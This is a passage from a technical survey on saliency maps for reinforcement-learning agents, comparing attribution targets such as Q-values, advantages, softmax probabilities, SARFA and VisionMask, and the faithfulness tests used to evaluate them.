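The critic's map may correctly show that a region mattered to the value of one frame, even if the agent has no general idea of a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues trained a similar agent on a version of Breakout that let them rearrange the game. They found a frame where the map highlighted a tunnel, then shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole scene. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right.

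The actor's map has the same weakness as the raw advantage, in that it can be bright where a change shifts every logit equally and so leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose an actor's logits are the toy network's advantages, $x_2$, 0 and $-x_2$, with $4x_1$ added to each. On a map like that of Greydanus and colleagues, hiding the score at $x_1 = 1$ gives a brightness of ½ × (16 + 16 + 16) = 24, while hiding the ball at $x_2 = 0.5$ gives ½ × (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.25. Subtracting the average logit first would reduce the score's brightness to zero and leave the ball's unchanged.

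The brightness of the actor's and critic's maps isn't comparable. The critic's output is in units of return, while logits have no natural unit. Rosynski and colleagues found the gradients of their A3C actors so small that they had to multiply them by 250 to make them visible, while the critics' gradients needed no scaling. If they used the probabilities, the actors' gradients could be small simply because the policy gave one action a probability near 1, even if the image strongly affected the logits. The slope of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at $p = 0.7$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$.

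Actor and critic maps don't always differ. Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, made gradient maps of both outputs for an A3C agent in a simple shooting game based on Doom. A monster stands somewhere along the far wall, and the agent can move left, move right or shoot. It earns 100 points for a kill and loses one point for each action. Both maps centred on the monster, as they should, because its position determines which way the agent should move and how many points it will lose on the way.

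The oxygen gauge in Seaquest plays a similar double role for an agent that has learned to surface. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) adds separate masks to the actor and the critic of an A3C agent. Each mask is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the branch's feature maps, so it is part of the calculation as well as a visualization of it. Only the version with both masks learned to refill its oxygen. It averaged about 6,700 points, while versions with one mask or none averaged about 2,700 to 2,800.

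The actor's mask was bright on the oxygen gauge just before the submarine rose and dark there once the tank was full. The critic's mask covered the whole gauge when the tank was full. As the oxygen ran down, the critic's mask shrank and the estimated state value fell.

To check that the masks mattered, the researchers inverted the actor's mask, so that bright areas became dark. Average scores fell by more than 90% in all six games tested, and in Seaquest the agent dropped to about 280 points. This shows that the network depends on its mask. It is weaker evidence that the mask explains a given move, since an inverted mask gives the later layers input unlike any they received in training.

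A second experiment came closer to answering that question. Just before the agent refilled its oxygen, Itaya and colleagues pasted a full gauge into the picture. The actor's mask went dark on the gauge in the next frame. The submarine kept rising for two frames and then turned back down, and the critic's mask spread over the whole gauge only after that. They conclude that the actor's mask reflects the current decision and the critic's reflects the game over a longer stretch of time. The experiment covers a single sequence, and the network's memory of earlier frames could account for some of the delay. But it tested how the agent acted when the gauge changed, which none of the Seaquest readings from gradient maps had done.

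## Targets that ask why this action and not another

Someone who asks why an agent moved left usually has another action in mind, such as staying put. Researchers call that alternative the *foil*. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes contrastive explanations as explaining why an agent chose one behaviour over another. A saliency map can explain this choice if its target compares the chosen action with its alternatives, because equal changes to every Q-value then cancel out.

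*Why the Agent Made that Decision* points out that this contrast matters more for agents than for image classifiers. A well-trained classifier gives the wrong classes probabilities close to zero, but an agent may rate its second choice only slightly below its first.

### The lead over a foil

The simplest contrastive target is the lead of the chosen action $a$ over a foil $b$:

$$D_{ab}(x) = Q(x,a) - Q(x,b)$$

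In the toy network, the Q-value of "left" exceeds that of "stay" by $x_2$ and that of "right" by $2x_2$, so the gradients of these differences are (0, 1) and (0, 2). The score, which was the brightest part of the Q-value's map, has zero gradient in both.

On a perturbation map of the lead, a positive score means that the region increases the chosen action's lead over the foil, and a negative score means that it reduces the lead. The cherry from the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, which was "good" under object saliency, scores −1 here because hiding it widens the lead of "right" over "left" from 1 to 2.

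These targets require someone to choose the foil. A ghost above Ms. Pac-Man may explain why she went right rather than up, but have nothing to do with why she went right rather than left. If the person asking has a foil in mind, the map should use it. Otherwise the runner-up is a reasonable default, which makes the target the action gap. This default fails when the runner-up duplicates the chosen action, as in Pong, where "up" and "up with fire" do the same thing. A map of the difference between their values would show only the network's small errors.

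Other kinds of explanation also let the user name a foil. Saulières describes a method that trains extra networks to estimate how much each type of future state contributes to a Q-value, then compares the agent's action with the user's. Five other works in his survey use a *counterfactual state*, a frame similar to the original in which the agent would have chosen the foil. These frames can be unconvincing. To show when an agent would go left instead of right in Ms. Pac-Man, one method produced a frame without Ms. Pac-Man. A later method moved her to the left part of the maze.

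A saliency map of the lead avoids that problem because it doesn't require inventing a frame. It shows which regions favour the agent's choice, but not what change would be enough to reverse it.

### Averaging over the alternatives

The centred advantage from the previous section is the average of the chosen action's leads over all $n$ actions, including its lead of zero over itself:

$$Q(x,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_b Q(x,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b \big(Q(x,a) - Q(x,b)\big)$$

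For "left" in the toy network, the ball's gradient is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. This matches the gradient for its lead over "stay" only because the Q-value of "stay" happens to equal the mean.

The centred advantage needs no foil, but it gives every alternative the same weight. In a game with 18 actions, an object that lowers one alternative's Q-value by 1.8 raises the chosen action's centred advantage by 0.1, whether that alternative was a close second or an action the agent would never take.

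Yan and colleagues used the advantage with a perturbation method in 2023. According to Saulières, they blur part of the frame as Greydanus and colleagues do and measure the change in the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Of the ten works on perturbation maps in his survey, only theirs uses the advantage.

Such a map depends on where $V$ comes from. Subtracting the mean Q-value gives a map of the centred advantage, while subtracting the highest can leave much of the map blank, as with the two kinds of dueling network. If a separate network estimates $V$, a region may shift $Q$ and $V by different amounts, and the difference will appear on the map even if it doesn't affect the choice of action.

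### The softmax probability

A third target gives more weight to the alternatives that come close. It turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}, \qquad \log P(a) = Q(a) - \log\sum_b e^{Q(b)}$$

Adding the same amount to every Q-value multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so $P(a)$ doesn't change. To find the gradient, differentiate the last term with the chain rule:

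$$\nabla \log\sum_b e^{Q(b)} = \frac{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}\,\nabla Q(b)}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}} = \sum_b P(b)\,\nabla Q(b)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the gradient of the chosen action's Q-value minus the probability-weighted average of all the gradients. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it is also a weighted average of the gradients of the leads:

$$\nabla \log P(a) = \nabla Q(a) - \sum_b P(b)\,\nabla Q(b) = \sum_b P(b)\,\big(\nabla Q(a) - \nabla Q(b)\big)$$

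In the toy network at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the Q-values of 11, 10.5 and 10 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The average gradient is (10, 1.32), and subtracting it from (10, 2) leaves (0, 0.68). The table compares this with the other targets:

| Target for "left" | Gradient (score, ball) | Fall with score hidden | Fall with ball hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over "stay" | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
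| Lead over "right" | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Centred advantage | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability | (0, 0.68) | 0 | 0.42 |

Using the probability or its logarithm as the target makes little difference. The gradient of $P(a)$ is $P(a)$ times the gradient of $\log P(a)$, so the two maps differ only in brightness. A perturbation method ranks the regions in the same order with either target.

The scale of the Q-values matters more. If the designer of the toy network had multiplied all rewards by 10, the Q-values would be 110, 105 and 100, and the agent would play as before. But the softmax would give "left" a probability of 0.993, and the ball's gradient in $\log P$ would fall from 0.68 to 0.07. Each lead would grow tenfold, but its map would stay the same once the program rescaled the brightness.

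This objection is weaker for an actor-critic agent. Its logits replace the Q-values in the formulas above, and their softmax is the policy the agent follows, so their scale is part of what there is to explain. A greedy Q-network never computes a softmax, so whoever makes the map has to pick a scale, usually by dividing the Q-values by a temperature, and should state that temperature with the map. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, as in the centred advantage, while a low one gives nearly all the weight outside the chosen action to the runner-up.

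In code, the lead and the log-probability are:

```
best = argmax(q_values(x))              # once, on the unaltered input
foil = an action chosen by the user, or the runner-up on x

lead(x2)     = q_values(x2)[best] - q_values(x2)[foil]
log_prob(x2) = log(softmax(q_values(x2) / temperature)[best])
```

### SARFA

Puri and colleagues presented SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution") at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They wanted a map to have two properties. *Specificity* means that a feature is bright only if removing it lowers the value of the explained action more than the values of the others. *Relevance* means that a feature is dark if removing it mainly changes how the other actions compare with each other.

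To measure specificity, SARFA uses the fall in the softmax probability of the chosen action $a$ when the state changes from $s$ to the altered state $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,a) - P(s',a)$$

To measure relevance, it leaves out $a$ and computes a second softmax over the remaining actions:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,b) = \frac{e^{Q(s,b)}}{\sum_{b' \neq a} e^{Q(s,b')}}, \qquad b \neq a$$

It then measures how far these probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and converts the result into a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1:

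$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',b)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',b)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,b)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

The feature's score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In the toy network, setting the score $x_1$ to 0 lowers all three Q-values by 10. No probability changes, so $\Delta p$ is 0, $K$ is 1 and $S$ is 0. Setting the ball's position $x_2$ to 0 makes all three Q-values equal. The probability of "left" falls from 0.51 to 0.33, so $\Delta p$ is about 0.17. With "left" excluded, the probabilities of "stay" and "right" change from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.5 each. This gives a divergence of about 0.03, a $K$ of about 0.97 and an $S$ of about 0.29.

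SARFA compares the full lists of Q-values from before and after the change, so it isn't an attribution target in the strict sense of a single number computed from one picture. It works only with perturbation methods, but this means it can also be used on programs without usable gradients, such as Stockfish.

Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it is low whenever either of its inputs is low. But when $\Delta p$ is much smaller than $K$, the score is close to $2\Delta p$, and $K$, the relevance part of the formula, has almost no effect. With $\Delta p = 0.01$, for example, cutting $K$ from 1 to 0.5 only lowers the score from 0.0198 to 0.0196.

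The formula also has a problem when $\Delta p$ is negative, which happens whenever removing a feature makes the chosen action more probable. Puri and colleagues describe $S$ as lying between 0 and 1 and give no rule for this case. For the cherry in Ms. Pac-Man, with only "left" and "right" to choose from, $\Delta p$ is about −0.15 and the formula gives −0.35. The formula can also return a large positive number. With $\Delta p = -0.6$ and $K = 0.5$, the score is 6, so a feature that counted strongly against the action would be the brightest on the map.

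Setting $S$ to zero whenever $\Delta p$ is negative avoids this and limits the map to evidence in favour of the action. Drawing the negative values of $\Delta p$ in a second colour would also show the evidence against it.

### A bishop move and three pieces

The main example in Puri and colleagues is a chess position in which Stockfish, playing white, moves its bishop to b6. There the bishop traps black's rook on a5 and queen on c7, and a white knight on a4 protects it. White's own queen, on d1, has no part in the plan. The paper doesn't list the Q-values, so the table uses invented ones, in units of one pawn, for this move, for the alternative of moving the bishop to b4, and for some third move:

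| Piece removed | Q: b6 | Q: b4 | Q: third move | Fall in Q of b6 | Fall in lead over b4 | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| White queen | −6 | −8 | −8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | −2 | −2 | −2 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black pawn on c6 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

Removing white's queen greatly weakens white's position whatever the next move is. A map of the Q-value, such as the one object saliency produces, therefore makes the queen the brightest of the three pieces. The value map of Greydanus and colleagues highlights it too. SARFA leaves the queen dark because removing it doesn't change the order of the three moves or the gaps between their values. The knight is bright on the SARFA map because the bishop on b6 would be unprotected without it.

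Removing the black pawn on c6 makes the bishop's move to b4 more attractive but doesn't change the value of the move to b6. Greydanus and colleagues' policy map highlights the pawn because removing it changes the move probabilities. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant to the move Stockfish played, and they introduced the relevance measure to reduce the highlighting of such pieces.

With the invented values, however, SARFA only dims the pawn. Its score is 0.34 and would be 0.35 if $K$ were 1, so the relevance measure hardly affects it. The units matter much more. Chess programs often count in hundredths of a pawn, which would multiply all these Q-values by 100. The softmax would then give the move to b6 a probability of almost exactly 1 with or without the pawn. The pawn's score would fall to practically zero, while the knight's would rise to 0.80. Puri and colleagues don't give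 a temperature for their softmax, so it is hard to know how much of the contrast in their chess maps comes from the relevance measure and how much from the scale.

Whether the pawn should be dark depends on the question. The pawn doesn't help the move to b6 succeed, but it is a good answer to why Stockfish moved the bishop to b6 rather than b4, because without it the two moves would be almost equally good. It scores 1.5 on a map of the lead over b4, and 0 if the foil is the third move. SARFA's relevance measure therefore lowers the scores of some features that explain why the agent rejected a particular alternative.

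SARFA also misses some reasons for a move because it only removes pieces, and only one at a time. An empty square never gets a score, although an open line or a missing defender is often why a move works. Two pieces that can do the same job may both go unhighlighted, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Puri and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest adding pieces as well as removing them, and altering several features at once.

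### Chess players and expert marks

To find out whether the maps help people, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The results were as follows:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
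| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players who saw SARFA maps solved more puzzles than those who saw no map, and did so faster. Players who saw either of the other two kinds of map did worse than those who saw no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused people by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

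The SARFA paper says that object saliency maps highlight few pieces and "therefore are marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no maps and took about 25 seconds longer. The paper's introduction also says that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut the time by 31% compared with existing approaches. In the table, however, it beat the better of the two existing approaches by about 32 percentage points in accuracy and only about 6% in time.

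The 16-point difference between SARFA and no map is probably not just luck, since each percentage comes from about 150 answers if the four conditions were equally common. But the paper doesn't report a statistical test, and answers from the same player or about the same puzzle aren't independent.

The study measures how useful the maps are as hints. A map of the correct move that highlights the pieces involved gives away part of the solution, so the study is a fair test of whether a map directs attention to the right part of the board. The poor results for the two rival methods show that a badly chosen target can mislead people. But a map can help people find the move without revealing how Stockfish chose it, just as a chess teacher's hint could.

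The same paper introduces 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA's maps matched the experts' marks better than either rival's maps did, scoring 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Puri and colleagues also tried $\Delta p$ alone, $K$ alone, and the average, geometric mean and minimum of the two. The harmonic mean agreed best with the experts, so the relevance measure seems to help in at least some positions, even if it does little in the invented example above.

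Agreement with experts differs from fidelity to the agent. Saulières cites an overview of evaluation methods that distinguishes fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the model's decision process, from persuasibility, which is whether users are satisfied with it. Suppose an agent finds the right move for a bad reason, like the Atari agents that read the answer from hint pixels. An accurate map of that agent would disagree with the experts and get a low score.

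The puzzles are defensible because a sound tactic depends on the same pieces for any competent player. If the bishop on b6 is unprotected, Black can take it, and a strong program's evaluation has to reflect that. The experts' marks are therefore better evidence about Stockfish than about a weak agent. Such marks are of little use for Atari, where there is seldom a single correct action and experts may not know which objects the agent needs.

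### Learning to draw contrastive maps

The methods so far compute a map for one frame at a time from a fixed formula. VisionMask, the method introduced in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* and presented at the conference IJCAI in 2025, instead trains a second network to draw the maps and builds the contrast between actions into its training. For each frame $s$, this network outputs one mask $m_i$ for every action $i$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask decides which parts of the frame the agent can see:

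$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

Here $r$ is a replacement picture, usually the game's background. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, then processes each masked frame. Write $z_{ij}$ for the logit of action $j$ when the agent sees the frame masked for action $i$. If the agent chose $a$ in the original frame, the two main parts of the training loss are, apart from a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_j e^{z_{aj}}}, \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_{aa}}}{\sum_i e^{z_{ia}}}$$

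$L_{\text{pos}}$ is the negative log-probability of $a$ on the frame masked for $a$. It is low if the visible parts of the frame are enough to make the agent choose $a$. $L_{\text{neg}}$ compares the logit of $a$ across the masks, and is low if that logit is much higher with the mask for $a$ than with the masks for other actions. $L_{\text{neg}}$ therefore discourages the network from drawing the same mask for every action.

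Two further terms keep the masks informative. The first penalises any preference among the actions when the agent sees the opposite of each mask, so that the parts the mask hides contain nothing useful for the decision. The second keeps the average value of each mask close to a chosen limit, since a mask that showed the whole frame would otherwise score very well. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* says that a mask should be allowed to be empty, but the printed formula uses an absolute difference, so it also penalises masks whose average falls below the limit.

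Of the two main terms, only $L_{\text{pos}}$ is unaffected by a change common to all the logits, because it takes them all from the same masked frame, while $L_{\text{neg}}$ takes them from different masked frames. In the earlier example, the actor's logits for left, stay and right are $x_2$, 0 and $-x_2$, with $4x_1$ added to each. If the mask for "left" shows only the ball and the other masks show nothing, $L_{\text{neg}}$ is 0.79. If the mask for "left" also shows the score, $L_{\text{neg}}$ falls to 0.02, although the score has no effect on any probability. Training could therefore reward a mask for including something irrelevant to the choice, though the limit on the mask's size works against this.

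The researchers tested VisionMask in six environments: *Super Mario Bros.*, three Atari games, a driving simulation and a game based on Doom. Their main measure was accuracy, the share of test frames in which the agent chose the same action when it saw only what the mask let through. The closest competitor was Explainer, a method from 2022 that also trains a network to draw masks but was designed for image classifiers:

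| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9% | 92.2% |
| Enduro | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Doom | 87.8% | 84.2% |
| Driving simulation | 98.1% | 95.0% |

SARFA did far worse in *Super Mario Bros.* and the Atari games but nearly as well in the driving simulation. VisionMask also came first on two related measures, which add or remove pixels in order of importance, with one exception in *Super Mario Bros.*

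These results are strong, but the comparison with SARFA isn't quite even. VisionMask trains its network to make the agent choose the same action from a masked frame, which is almost exactly what the accuracy figure measures. SARFA scores one small region at a time and has no such training. Explainer is the fairer comparison, and there the researchers credit the improvement to the contrast between actions. But the two methods also differ in how they limit mask size, and the published experiments that remove parts of the loss always keep the contrastive term, $L_{\text{neg}}$, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from it.

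In a separate study, 63 people looked at nine frames with the agent's action and VisionMask's map, and more than 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the decisions. The study had no comparison group that saw a different map or no map, and participants didn't have to predict or solve anything. The chess study is more informative here because it measured what people could do with the maps.

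The researchers also edited a few frames to see whether the highlighted objects affected the agent's choice. In one frame of *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario moved left and the map highlighted a Piranha Plant. When they removed the plant, the agent jumped right instead, which is direct evidence that the plant was why it moved left rather than jumping right, at least in that frame. In *Seaquest*, the map for firing highlighted both a shark and the oxygen bar. Removing the shark stopped the agent from firing, but the published example doesn't include the same test for the oxygen bar.

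## Tests of whether a map matches its target

A saliency map can highlight sensible objects and still misrepresent what its target depends on. Researchers test how faithfully a map reflects the network by changing the network or its input and comparing the results with the map.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, did this for five perturbation methods. They trained one deep Q-network on each of four games and used 1,000 frames per game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The five methods differ both in how they alter the frame and in what they measure:

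| Method | Change to the frame | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (Zeiler and Fergus) | Covers one small square at a time | Fall in the chosen action's Q-value |
| Noise Sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues) | Blurs one small circle at a time | Squared changes in all the Q-values, added up |
| RISE | Applies many random masks | Average Q-value of the chosen action when a pixel is visible |
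| LIME | Blacks out random sets of similarly coloured patches | Weight of each patch in a simple model fitted to the agent's output |
| SARFA (Puri and colleagues) | Covers one small circle at a time | Change in the chosen action's softmax share, adjusted for relevance |

### Randomising the network

The first test is a *sanity check*, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back one layer at a time. Researchers redraw the map after each step. If the new map still looks like the original, the method can't be showing much of what the network learned in the randomized layers.

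Huber and colleagues measured how similar the maps were in pixel rank order, local structure, and edge directions. Pairs of random maps scored between about 0.01 and 0.04 on these three measures, so an unrelated map should score close to zero. They also compared each new map with the negative of the original, so that a change of sign alone wouldn't count as a difference.

Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, probably because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the network's weights are. Noise Sensitivity clearly failed, because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized.

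To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of pooling the Q-values of all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. They concluded that the original formula picks up a general change in the outputs rather than a change specific to the chosen action.

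A little algebra shows why pooling has this effect. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when a region is blurred, and $w_a$ the output weights for action $a$. The Q-value of $a$ then changes by $w_a \cdot \Delta h$, and the pooled score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (w_a \cdot \Delta h)^2$$

If the weights are random and independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score for $n$ actions is

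$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h \rVert^2$$

Even with a random output layer, the map tends to be bright wherever blurring changes the hidden layer a lot. A map for a single action uses the unsquared change $w_a \cdot \Delta h$, which can be positive or negative, and new random weights will usually alter the pattern.

This matters for the choice of target because, in an ordinary deep Q-network, the output layer is the only layer with separate weights for each action. A map that barely depends on that layer can't distinguish one action from another.

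Passing the check proves much less, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient. A map of the greedy action's Q-value and a map of its advantage should both change when the output layer does, so passing the check doesn't show which one explains the agent's choice.

The same work lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed the original check. Rosynski and colleagues mainly used that method to map the value and advantage streams, so the details of those maps may be unreliable. The method must still have been somewhat sensitive to the network, because they found a wrongly connected layer through the maps.

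### Uncovering the frame

The second test, called the *insertion test*, checks whether the brightest pixels on a map matter most to a chosen output. It starts with a frame in which every pixel is black or random noise, restores the real pixels in order of their brightness on the map, brightest first, and records the output after each step. If the map is good, the output should rise early, so the area under the curve of output against pixels restored should be large.

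An 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and Huber and colleagues restored 84 of them at a time. They always measured the output for the action that the map explained, even if the agent would have chosen another action when shown the partly covered frame. They didn't use the opposite test, which deletes the pixels that are brightest in the map first, because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

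Their main innovation was to run the test with two outputs: the action's Q-value, divided by its value in the original frame, and the action's centred advantage. They treat the first as a test of what matters to the state value and the second as a test of what matters to the choice of action. But a Q-value includes both the state value and the action's advantage, so the first test doesn't isolate state value.

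The toy dueling network shows how the two tests can favour different maps. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, "left" has a Q-value of 11 and a centred advantage of 0.5. Start with both inputs at zero and restore them one at a time:

| Restored first | Q-value after each step | Area, Q-value ÷ 11 | Advantage after each step | Area, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0, 10, 11 | 0.70 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.125 |
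| Ball | 0, 1, 11 | 0.30 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.375 |

A map that ranks the score above the ball does better than a map with the opposite ranking when both are tested against the Q-value, but does worse when they are tested against the advantage. Neither map is wrong about the output it is meant to explain.

The Atari agents gave the same pattern. These are the average areas when the covered pixels were black, with maps of random numbers for comparison:

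| Game | Output measured | Occlusion | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| | Advantage | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| | Advantage | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| | Advantage | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| | Advantage | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

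In every game, occlusion did better than SARFA on the Q-value and worse on the advantage. This is expected from their formulas, since occlusion measures the Q-value itself and SARFA is unaffected by any change that all the Q-values share.

In Ms. Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the displayed score as relevant, while all the other methods frequently highlighted it. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but under the rules a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. It has the same role as $x_1$ in the toy network. Huber and colleagues based this finding on looking at maps, not on a measurement, and we can't tell from the rules whether this agent used the score to choose its moves.

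### How far to trust the scores

LIME scored highest in Breakout, with up to 7.48 on the Q-value and 0.71 on the advantage, depending on how it divided the frame into patches. In the same game, SARFA did worse than a random map on the Q-value, as did occlusion on the advantage. LIME also narrowly beat occlusion on the Q-value in Space Invaders. The clearest contrast between occlusion and SARFA therefore comes from Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, the two games the agents played badly.

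Results also varied widely from frame to frame. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion averaged 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2, and SARFA averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the averages are a poor guide to any single frame. If the 1,000 frames were independent, the uncertainty in occlusion's average would be only about 0.1, and the difference between the two averages would be unlikely to be chance. But the frames aren't independent, because they come from one agent's continuous play.

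Some scores are also oddly large. The Q-value curve ends at 1 because the last step restores the original frame. An area of 5.65 means that partly covered frames had, on average, more than five times the original frame's Q-value. Maps therefore score higher when their first few pixels push the Q-value far above the original instead of recovering it. Dividing by the original Q-value also gives great weight to frames where that value is small, and Ms. Pac-Man's Q-values ranged from about 1 to about 50 across frames.

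The most serious problem is that the ranking of methods depends on what covers the hidden pixels. When Huber and colleagues used random noise instead of black, random maps beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Ms. Pac-Man, a random map scored 0.85 on the Q-value, compared with 0.54 for occlusion and 0.76 for SARFA.

They then changed how the two methods make their maps, using grey squares for occlusion and blurred circles for SARFA. This improved most of the results with random noise but brought those with black pixels down to about the level of random maps:

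| Game, with random noise | Output measured | Grey occlusion | Blurred SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-value | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| | Advantage | 0.44 | 1.12 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 3.54 | 1.13 |
| | Advantage | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 0.07 | −0.75 |
| | Advantage | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The contrast between the two targets remains in Ms. Pac-Man. For the advantage, it is slight in Frostbite and disappears in Space Invaders. Both the target and the type of perturbation affect the result, and a method can look bad just because the test covers pixels differently from the method.

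To give every method a fair chance, Huber and colleagues also chose each one's settings by how well it did on the insertion test, after trying 4,918 combinations in all. The scores therefore show how well the methods do when tuned for this kind of test. Occlusion and SARFA differ in the shape of their patches and in their formulas, as well as in their targets. A cleaner experiment on the target would keep occlusion's black squares and change only the quantity being measured, from the Q-value to the centred advantage.

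Newer work on classifiers points to similar difficulties. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an insertion test that starts from a blurred image and a deletion test that sets pixels to zero, so even the standard pair of tests hides pixels in different ways. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, notes that results also depend on the size of the altered regions and on whether the test measures the predicted class or the true one. Choosing which class to measure is like choosing a target in reinforcement learning. A test of a map for the predicted class should measure the predicted class, just as a test of an advantage map should measure the advantage.

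### Changing the game instead of the pixels

An insertion test feeds the network pictures that never occur in play. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by changing the game itself with ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can move objects or change the score. The altered frames still follow the game's rules for drawing the screen.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) tested the explanations people draw from saliency maps. It proposed that each explanation state which objects are highlighted, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and how that leads it to behave. The study trained A2C agents, which are closely related to A3C agents, and tested three claims using gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps. In the test of the first claim, about tunnels in Breakout, the highlight did not follow the tunnel as it moved.

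The second concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
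- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The experiment ran each of the four versions 50 times and followed the first 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward in all four, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss differed between versions. The brightness of the score on the saliency map hardly changed. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27.

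The maps correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing it disrupted the agent's play, but they didn't show how it mattered or which changes would do the most harm. The result also complicates the finding about Ms. Pac-Man, because an agent can come to depend on a score that the rules make irrelevant. A map that leaves the score dark is therefore not necessarily more accurate than one that highlights it.

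The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed brighter on the map when they came close. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency showed no consistent link between brightness and distance, while perturbation maps showed a weak one, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies. If closeness made an enemy bright, moving it towards the player should have brightened it, but the effect was close to zero for nearly every enemy with all three kinds of map.

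They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting ideas about an agent but can't confirm them. That seems right for the claims they tested, but it doesn't mean the maps misrepresented their targets. As Huber and colleagues point out, a claim can fail because the map is unfaithful or because a person read too much into it.

The map may also explain the wrong target. An enemy just to the right should reduce the lead of "right" over "left", but a map that pools the changes in all the logits can be bright on an enemy for many other reasons. The claim about nearby enemies would be easier to test by mapping that lead and then moving the enemy as before.

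### Comparing agents that have different outputs

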